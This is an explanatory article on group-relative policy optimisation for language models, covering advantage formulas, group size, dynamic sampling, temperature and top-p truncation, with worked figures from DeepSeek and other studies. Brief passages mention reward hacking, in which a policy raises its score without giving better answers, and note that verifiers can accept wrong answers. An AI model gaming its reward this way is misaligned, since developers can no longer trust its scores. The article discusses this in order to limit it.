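# Bounded exploration in group-relative policy optimisation: samples, temperature, KL limits and verifier reliability

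## How group-relative policy optimisation trains a model

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and changes the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. About a year later, it released DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO popular. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge of follow-up algorithms since then, many of which keep the group comparison but change other parts of the method.

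### What reinforcement learning adds after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Both stages teach the model to imitate existing text.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the model writes itself. It requires a way to distinguish good answers from bad ones, but no worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning on the hypothesis that human-written reasoning might limit what the model tries. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

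The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning begins. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is its numerical score.

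Rewards come from either a verifier or a reward model. A verifier checks whether a response is correct, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one or by running tests on a program, and usually returns 1 or 0. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict a quality score. Its training data are usually pairs of responses with a preference between them. For example, DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged. Training against verifiers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and training against a model of human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

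The difference matters most once the policy starts to change, because a reward model's scores are trustworthy mainly for responses like those it learned from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a rule-based verifier removes this problem, since the rule applies in the same way however the policy changes. They therefore train without any penalty on distance from the starting model. A fixed rule can still be wrong, however. DeepSeek also chose rules for its reasoning tasks, after observing that neural reward models were open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without giving better answers.

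Rules work for fewer tasks, though. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer method for tasks without a checkable answer, in which the policy itself judges responses against a written rubric and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its answering. The judge is still a reward model in the sense used here, because a neural network produces the score.

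Researchers often report results as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, about 57%, so pass@8 can be much higher than pass@1. A majority vote instead takes the most common answer among the samples, which doesn't require knowing which answer is right. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's score on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%.

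Liu and colleagues use pass@8 to gauge whether a starting model can explore at all, because a policy that never produces a correct response to a question earns no reward for training to use. They put 500 competition-style questions to six models and found that all six could sample correct answers.

### One step, from samples to update

Suppose the prompt is a competition problem and the group size $G$ is 16. The trainer keeps a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and samples 16 rollouts from it. If only one rollout ends in the right answer, the verifier gives it a reward of 1 and gives the other fifteen 0.

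GRPO now converts rewards into advantages. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The mean here is 1/16, or 0.0625. For rewards of 0 and 1 with $k$ correct rollouts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which comes to $\sqrt{15}/16$, about 0.242. The correct rollout's advantage is therefore

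$$\frac{15/16}{\sqrt{15}/16}=\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87,$$

and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{15}$, about −0.26. The sixteen advantages add up to zero, so the single success carries as much weight as the fifteen failures together. (Had all sixteen rewards been equal, every advantage would have been zero.)

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so GRPO in this form does not distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. If a ten-line solution is wrong because of one line, the update lowers the probability of all ten. The sound lines recover only over many groups, to the extent that they appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* also explored a version with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, which assigns credit more precisely but needs a model that can score steps.

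The optimiser then compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The update pushes up the ratio of current to old probability where the advantage is positive and pushes it down where the advantage is negative. Clipping removes a token's contribution once its ratio has left a band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours. The last term in the objective penalises the policy's distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy.

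Put together, GRPO maximises the following objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

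- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which are what training changes, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that they define.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts $q$ from the training set and over the groups of rollouts $o_1,\dots,o_G$ that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produces for them.
- $G$ is the number of rollouts in a group.
- $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and dividing by it turns the sum over tokens into an average.
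- $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything in the rollout before it.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of that token's new probability to its old one.
- $\hat A_i$ is the advantage, which sets the direction and the weight of the push.
- $\varepsilon$ is the clip range, and the minimum picks the more cautious of the clipped and unclipped values.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
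- $\beta$, the KL coefficient, sets the price of that distance.

*DeepSeekMath* defines the ratio for each token, while the *DeepSeek-R1* report defines it for a whole response. The per-token form is the one to keep in mind, and DeepSeek returned to it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a later model.

### Why the group serves as the baseline

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that was standard in RLHF. PPO also clips its updates, but it measures each token against the prediction of a second network, the value model, which estimates from a partial response how much reward is still to come. This network is typically about as large as the policy. As *DeepSeek-R1* points out, a long chain of reasoning may revise or contradict its earlier steps, which makes it hard for the value model to predict the final reward from the first half.

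GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's mean reward in its place. Each rollout's own reward is included in the mean it is compared with, but this makes almost no difference. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that comparing a rollout with the whole group gives the same result as comparing it with only the other rollouts, multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. For a group of 16 that factor is 15/16, and a small change in the learning rate compensates for it. Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an idealised algorithm with access to the true value function.

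GRPO doesn't necessarily reach results that PPO can't. When DeepSeek compared the two on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at the usual default for one of its settings but came close to GRPO after tuning. GRPO avoids that tuning and doesn't need the memory and computation that a second large network would take.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

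The division by the standard deviation is the contested part of the formula. Liu and colleagues proposed removing it, along with the division by response length, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, so the one success in the group of 16 gets 0.94 instead of 3.87, and each failure gets −0.06.

The shrinking isn't uniform across prompts, so a larger learning rate wouldn't undo it. Bay and Yearick show that for rewards of 0 and 1, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the GRPO update on a prompt is exactly the standard deviation $\sigma$ times a direction that points from the incorrect rollouts to the correct ones. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$.

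| Group of 16 | 1 correct | 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO: advantage of a correct rollout | 3.87 | 1.00 |
| GRPO: advantage of an incorrect rollout | −0.26 | −1.00 |
| GRPO: multiplier on the update ($\sigma$) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| No division: advantage of a correct rollout | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| No division: advantage of an incorrect rollout | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| No division: multiplier on the update ($\sigma^2$) | 0.06 | 0.25 |

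Under GRPO, an evenly split group therefore counts about twice as much as the group with one success. Without the division, it would count more than four times as much. Liu and colleagues call GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, goes further, stating that such prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, where the useful information is. This is true only of the rare outcome in the group, the 3.87 in the table, and the group as a whole still moves the policy less than an evenly split one would.

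Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the trainer wants to maximise. Without the division, training maximises the plain success probability $p$. With it, and with large groups, training maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which is steeper near 0 and 1, so progress on problems that the policy almost never solves counts for more. Bay and Yearick estimate, from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, that the division raises the share of the training signal going to problems with solve rates near 0 or 1 from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Each simulated prompt was a single adjustable probability with no language model behind it, so the result is better evidence for the algebra than for which formula works better in practice.

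The division by length also spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives. Training therefore favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Incorrect responses on five benchmarks were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Some of the lengthening that observers had interpreted as deeper reasoning may therefore come from the GRPO formula.

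DeepSeek has adopted half of the change. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, but it still divides by length. "GRPO" in a recent report can therefore mean either version of the advantage.

### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-V4

The first GRPO run, for *DeepSeekMath*, was rather different from later ones. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per prompt, set $\beta$ to 0.04, and made a single update after each round of sampling. A learned reward model scored the rollouts. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school problems.

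Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of DeepSeek's training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-V4, previewed in April 2026, the company trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, using GRPO at settings close to those of its earlier work. It then merged more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' next-token probabilities on them. Distillation replaced the stage in which the previous model had learned all its domains together through GRPO. DeepSeek (2026) says that V4.1-Flash, the successor from September 2026, kept the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and credits the model's results partly to reinforcement learning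 on a larger scale.

### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek-R1 is a convenient example because its report gives most of the settings. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran a stage of GRPO. After another round of fine-tuning, it ran a second GRPO stage of 1,700 steps.

| Setting | Value in DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt ($G$) | 16 |
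| Prompts per training step | 32, which makes 512 rollouts |
| Sampling temperature | 1 in the first stage, 0.7 in the second |
| Clip range ($\varepsilon$) | 10 |
| KL coefficient ($\beta$) | 0.001 |
| Reference model | The latest policy replaces it every 400 steps |
| Reuse of samples | 8,192 rollouts at a time, split into 16 mini-batches, each used once |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| Reward for reasoning tasks | Rules for correctness and format, with equal weight |

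A sampling temperature above 1 flattens the next-token distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. DeepSeek lowered the temperature in the second stage because higher values were producing incoherent text. The clip range of 10 is very wide, allowing a token's probability to grow elevenfold before clipping stops the update from raising it further. DeepSeek reports that a smaller range cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable.

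The row on reuse shows why the objective includes the ratio $\rho$. Training samples 8,192 rollouts from the policy at once, then updates the policy 16 times on them, so by the last update the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the text. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, with the same group size, learning rate, KL coefficient and temperature.

For mathematics, the accuracy reward required the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the reference. For code, the accuracy reward came from running test cases. The format reward was for placing the reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a third reward in R1 for keeping the reasoning in one language, though this slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek used reward models only for general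 prompts in the second stage, and applied the preference-based reward only in the last 400 steps to limit reward hacking.

This recipe has several separate limits. Group size and temperature govern what the policy samples, and a solution that never appears among the 16 rollouts can't earn a reward. The clip range and learning rate govern how far one update moves the policy. The KL coefficient restrains the policy's drift over the whole run, but only relative to a reference model that is updated every 400 steps. The verifier determines which sampled responses count as successes. If it accepts a wrong one, the other settings can slow the policy's movement towards that response but can't reverse it.

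## The number of samples per prompt

The chance that a prompt's rollouts include a correct solution depends on the group size $G$ and on $p$, the probability that a single rollout is correct. If $p$ is 1%, a group of 16 contains no correct solution about 85% of the time.

### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. As in the calculation of pass@k, all $G$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of at least one success is

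$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^G.$$

One success isn't always enough for learning, because a group in which every rollout succeeds also has equal rewards. The reward gives a signal only in a mixed group, meaning one whose rewards differ. All $G$ rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$, and subtracting this case as well gives

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ | $G=512$ |
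|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (or 99.9%) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40.1% |
| 1% (or 99%) | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a problem the policy solves 99% of the time produces mixed groups as rarely as one it solves 1% of the time. On hard problems $p^G$ is negligible, so the chance of a mixed group is almost equal to the chance of at least one success in the group.

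When $pG$ is well below 1, doubling the group size $G$ nearly doubles the chance of at least one success. Reaching a 50% chance takes about $0.69/p$ rollouts, which is 69 at a success rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. The success rate $p$ depends on both the policy and the sampling temperature. Any answer the verifier accepts counts as a success, so a larger group is also more likely to include a wrong answer that passes.

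### Uniform groups and dynamic sampling

In a uniform group, every rollout has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. This is true whether a group contains sixteen failures that each stop one step short of the answer or sixteen nonsensical answers. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. If the objective includes a KL penalty, that term still acts on these rollouts.

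Uniform groups also weaken the update from the rest of the batch. DeepSeek-R1 trained on 32 prompts per step. If 20 of the 32 groups are uniform, the update averages 20 zeros with the contributions of the other 12 prompts, which makes it smaller and noisier.

The usual remedy is dynamic sampling, which comes from DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), a popular variant of GRPO. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trainer samples more prompts than it needs, discards the uniform groups, and resamples until the batch has its full number of mixed ones. The paper notes that this step added more accuracy in the original DAPO experiments than any of the method's three other changes. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a version that collects 256 mixed groups of 8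 rollouts at a time. It draws batches of prompts until it has them all, and stops with an error if 32 batches aren't enough.

Replacing filtered samples requires extra generation. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 41% of samples passed the filter in a run with 16 rollouts per prompt, so the trainer generated about 2.4 rollouts for each one it used. With 512 rollouts per prompt, the share rose to 62%. If a prompt's success rate is between 1% and 99%, a group of 512 rollouts will contain both successes and failures at least 99.4% of the time. Nearly all of the 38% filtered out must therefore have come from prompts that the policy almost never or almost always solved.

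The filter also changes which prompts the policy learns from. With groups of 16, a prompt that the policy solves 50% of the time enters the batch almost seven times as often as one it solves 1% of the time.

Gan and colleagues see a further drawback to dynamic sampling on hard prompts. They prove that discarding uniform groups multiplies the average advantage of an incorrect rollout by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$ and that of a correct rollout by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$. At a success rate $p$ of 10% and a group size $G$ of 8, the factors are 1.92 and 1.00. They conclude that dynamic sampling prioritises avoiding the policy's past mistakes over reinforcing its rare successes.

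The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Filtering leaves every advantage within a mixed group unchanged, and those advantages still add up to zero. The average for incorrect rollouts grows only because it no longer includes the zeros from all-wrong groups. Gan and colleagues propose doubling the advantage of correct rollouts in groups where fewer than half succeed, which may be useful whatever its justification. With this change, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5 points higher than with the best of GRPO, DAPO and one other variant, for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

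### Prompts that never yield a success

Dynamic sampling replaces a prompt that gave no signal with a different prompt, so it can't produce a success on the original. If $p$ is zero, no group size can produce one either. A very small $p$ is nearly as bad, since at one in a million a group of 512 contains a success only 0.05% of the time. The policy's effective support is the set of responses likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. If a prompt's correct solutions are all outside that set, getting a success requires outside help, such as a hint or a teacher's solution.

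Developers can also remove such prompts in advance. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek synthesised tasks for agents and kept only those with non-zero pass@100. This filter mostly removes tasks on which nearly every group would be uniform, but some of the tasks it removes are possible. A task with a success rate of 1% has a 63% chance of being kept, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 10% chance.

These calculations hold $p$ fixed, but training changes it. All prompts share the same parameters, so what the policy learns on easier prompts can raise its success rate on harder ones. An increase in $p$ from 0.1% to 1% would raise the chance of a mixed group of 16 from 1.6% to 14.9%, and the prompt could then start to contribute a signal of its own.

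Some evidence supports this kind of transfer. Zhang and Zhang tracked 63 problems from the MATH-500 test set that their starting model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had failed in all of 32 attempts. Training never used these problems, so any improvement on them had to come from training on other problems. The trained policies solved some of them within 32 samples. But 32 failures are weak evidence that the starting model could not solve a problem, because a model with a 1% success rate on a problem would fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time. The finding supports the claim that training makes rare successes more common. It is harder to establish whether training also creates successes where there were none, and doing so requires a careful comparison with the starting model.

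Transfer can also be harmful. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems that it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. By the end of training, its success rate had fallen close to zero on some of these problems, even as it improved on others. The researchers call this interference, because an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

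They also compared a training set containing only problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts with one in which half of those problems were replaced by easier ones. The replacement slightly lowered performance on the hard problems but prevented most of the forgetting on the easier ones. Adding very easy problems, which the model already solved 60% to 90% of the time, didn't help and sometimes made results worse. So the model may still learn to solve a problem it has never solved, but adding easier problems doesn't reliably help it do so.

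### Sharing out a fixed budget

If rollouts were free, the group could simply be very large. In practice, generating them takes up most of the computation, and Cheng and colleagues write the total number of rollouts in a run as

$$C=B\times G\times M,$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts per update and $M$ is the number of updates. With $C$ fixed, doubling the group size means halving the number of prompts per update or the number of updates.

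Suppose a policy solves each of a set of problems 1% of the time. Using 512 rollouts on one problem almost certainly produces a mixed group, while using 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems produces 4.8 mixed groups on average. The expected number of correct rollouts is 5.1 either way, so larger groups only concentrate the successes on fewer prompts.

A larger group makes the update more precise. In the web version of *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues show that, when training on a single problem, averaging over more rollouts leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and divides its variance by the number of rollouts. On this account, a small group gives noisy but unbiased information about rare successes, and the theory for a single problem favours using the compute budget for more updates.

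Zhou and colleagues derive an optimal compromise between rollouts and prompts. For a simplified GRPO without the standard deviation, clipping or the KL penalty, their upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one depends on $B$ and $G$ through

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the ideal update differs from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts can average this out. The constant $c_2$ measures the noise from sampling responses. The last term covers the extra noise from using a group's mean reward in place of the true success rate, and it shrinks quickly as groups grow. If the number of rollouts per update is fixed at $N=BG$, the expression becomes

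$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G}\right),\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad G^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_3}{c_1}}.$$

The budget $N$ multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change where the minimum lies. The same holds for a budget that covers the whole run. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the optimal group size universal, meaning that it doesn't depend on the budget or the length of training, though the constants still vary with the model and the data.

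Their own tests support this only weakly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per update, using six group sizes from 4 to 128 and five runs for each. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per update, and 128 with 4,096. Each of those results comes from a single run, and all 18 accuracies lie between 74.9% and 78.2%. With differences this small, the best size is hard to identify, but a moderately wrong choice also lowers accuracy only slightly.

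Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, using about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models, and reached a different conclusion. They varied the group size from 8 to 2,048 and the number of prompts per update from 32 to 1,024. The best group size increased with the total budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and groups of 2,048 brought no further gain. Runs with small groups improved faster at first but plateaued sooner.

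On a harder set, with initial success rates of at most about 6%, the best group size also grew with the budget but stopped growing at a lower value, and groups of 512 gave worse final results. Although it takes many samples to find a success on a hard problem, Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups spend much of the budget on problems that stay unsolved. Smaller groups allow more updates on the problems where the policy has already begun to succeed.

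The two accounts conflict over whether the best group size depends on the budget, and the evidence favours Cheng and colleagues, at least when training passes over the same problems many times. Their budgets cover a far wider range. The formula from Zhou and colleagues also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh prompts, and they suspect that the finite number of prompts explains the shift to 128 in their own results. Interference is another possible explanation. When Cheng and colleagues compared runs with equal numbers of rollouts, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly across problems, while groups of 8 pushed some problems towards perfect scores and left more of the others unsolved.

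The best group size also depends on the number of training problems. When the training set shrank from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

### Larger groups at a fixed number of updates

Another way to test group size is to hold the number of updates constant and let the amount of computation rise. Zhang and Zhang did this with their own method, Gibbs-gap policy optimisation, which compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does but uses a different objective. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 8,000 updates with groups of 4, 8 and 16. Every update used 32 mixed groups, so the model trained on four times as many rollouts with groups of 16 as with groups of 4. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

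| Rollouts per prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46.51 | 65.97 | 73.17 |
| 8 | 46.60 | 66.22 | 73.90 |
| 16 | 46.88 | 66.80 | 75.10 |

Quadrupling the group size raised pass@1 by 0.37 points and pass@32 by 1.93 points, but each row comes from one random seed. In a separate comparison that repeated the middle setting with three seeds, pass@1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, so the pass@1 gain is barely distinguishable from noise. The pass@32 gain looks more substantial, although there is no estimate of its variation between seeds.

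The formula for mixed groups would lead us to expect a larger gain at 32 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 3.9% of groups of 4 are mixed, compared with 14.9% of groups of 16, so more hard problems pass the filter when groups are larger. Learning on these problems mostly increases the number that the policy can solve occasionally, which affects pass@32 more than pass@1. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on their hard set, where the group size that maximised the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts was larger than the one that maximised the share solved in all four.

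### From 16 rollouts to 512

*BroRL* tests a much larger increase, from 16 to 512 rollouts per prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained for 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt and was no longer improving much. They continued its training in two separate runs. One kept 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts per step. The other used 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, which gave eight times as many rollouts per step. The scores below cover mathematics, programming and Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks.

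| Further training | Rollouts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 per prompt, 535 steps | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 per prompt, 107 steps | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 per prompt, 191 steps | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because their numbers of rollouts are close. Training with larger groups gave scores 0.6 points higher in mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on Reasoning Gym. It also took less time, since the hardware generated samples about twice as fast when many of them shared a prompt. After roughly equal training time, the average improvement across more than 10,000 problem instances was a third of a percentage point, which was statistically significant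 but small.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* also reports a longer run with 512 rollouts. After 419 steps and 393.9 hours, the scores were 63.66, 56.64 and 63.40. The code score rose considerably, but there is no equally long run with 16 rollouts to compare it with.

The experiment supports the view that the plateau at 16 rollouts wasn't a fixed limit of the model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of group size alone, because the number of prompts per step and the learning rate also changed. Liu, Lu and colleagues tried no sizes between 16 and 512, so it's unclear whether 64 or 128 would have done as well. On a few benchmarks, neither setting brought consistent gains, and the researchers suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

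They also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. Probabilities must add up to 1, so changing the probability of the sampled responses shifts that of everything else, including correct responses that weren't in the group. In their analysis of a single update, the sampled part can only increase the total probability of correct responses, while the unsampled part can increase or reduce it. The expected size of the unsampled part depends on

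$$\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^G,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $(1-p_i)^G$ is the chance that it doesn't appear in the group. The sum shrinks as $G$ grows. In a simulation with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct, very large groups eliminated the cases in which a correct option lost probability.

However, each option in that analysis is a single token. When responses are several thousand tokens long, 512 samples leave nearly all possible responses unseen. The theory explains how small groups can do harm, but it doesn't guarantee that 512 samples are enough to prevent it.

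### Giving some prompts more samples than others

All of these experiments give every prompt in a run the same number of rollouts, which is wasteful when success rates differ. Suppose the trainer has 32 rollouts for two prompts, one with a success rate of 50% and the other with 1%. An even split makes the first group almost certain to be mixed and gives the second a 14.9% chance. Moving ten rollouts to the harder prompt lowers the first group's chance to 96.9% and raises the second's to 23.0%. The expected number of mixed groups rises from 1.15 to 1.20 with the same total number of rollouts.

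The success rates aren't known in advance, however, so the trainer has to estimate them from the rollouts. Eight failures in a row could mean that the model can't solve a prompt, but they would also occur 66% of the time at a success rate of 5%. *XRPO* (2026) presents a variant of GRPO that gives more rollouts to the prompts where additional samples should reduce uncertainty the most. It also adds worked examples to prompts that earn no reward.

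Compared with existing methods, including GRPO, XRPO improved pass@1 by up to 4% and majority-vote accuracy over 32 samples by up to 6% on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Training converged up to 2.7 times as fast. XRPO also gives extra weight to correct responses that the policy was unlikely to produce, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the uneven allocation.

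## Temperature, truncated sampling and loss of variety

A policy's chance of solving a problem depends on both its parameters and how the trainer samples from it. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Temperature rescales the logits before they become probabilities, so it changes which solutions are likely to appear in a group of a given size.

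### How temperature changes the odds

At temperature $T$, the probability of sampling token $i$ is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the token's logit and $p_i$ is its probability at temperature 1. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the exponent $1/T$ is 1.43. Raising the three probabilities to this power gives 0.860, 0.032 and 0.0014, and dividing each by their sum gives about 96.3%, 3.6% and 0.16%. At 1.2, the same calculation gives 85.5%, 12.5% and 2.0%.

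These differences compound over a response. Suppose a correct solution needs the 9% token at three positions, perhaps to start an unusual line of argument and follow it through. Suppose also that it has 100 other positions with the same three probabilities, where the 1% token would be a fatal mistake.

| Temperature | All three rare tokens | No fatal mistake | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0046% | 85.6% | 0.0040% |
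| 1.0 | 0.073% | 36.6% | 0.027% |
| 1.2 | 0.197% | 13.1% | 0.026% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes the three rare tokens 2.7 times as likely to appear together, but the extra mistakes cancel the gain. With 200 risky positions instead of 100, a temperature of 1.2 would do no better than 0.7, and both would find the solution about a third as often as a temperature of 1. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so a higher temperature usually does less harm than this. Still, a temperature that works for short answers can be too high for long ones.

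In the second stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text there too. This choice was about sample quality, and it doesn't show that a policy learns to reason better at 0.7.

### Top-p, top-k and the sampling mask

A trainer can also exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens to add up to 1.

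In the example, the first two tokens together have 99%, so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 removes the third. The remaining probabilities become 90.9% and 9.1%. If the sampler first applies a temperature of 0.7, the leading token alone has 96.3%, and top-p removes both alternatives. The solution that needs three 9% tokens then has a probability of zero and can't be sampled, however large the group. At a temperature of 1.2, the first two tokens together have 98.0%, so top-p removes only the third. A high temperature with top-p can therefore make moderately rare tokens more common while excluding the least likely ones.

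DeepSeek considers truncation useful in training because extremely unlikely tokens would otherwise be sampled and become targets for the update. But truncation creates a mismatch in the GRPO objective's ratio of new to old probability. If the sampler gave the leading token 90.9% after truncation and the trainer computes 90% over the full vocabulary, the ratio is 0.99 instead of 1 before any update.

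Removing the token causes a more serious problem for the ratio, which relies on importance sampling. Importance sampling reweights samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another, and it works only if the first distribution can produce everything the second can. Here the policy being updated still gives the third token a probability of 1%, but the sampler never produces it, so reweighting can't correct for its absence.

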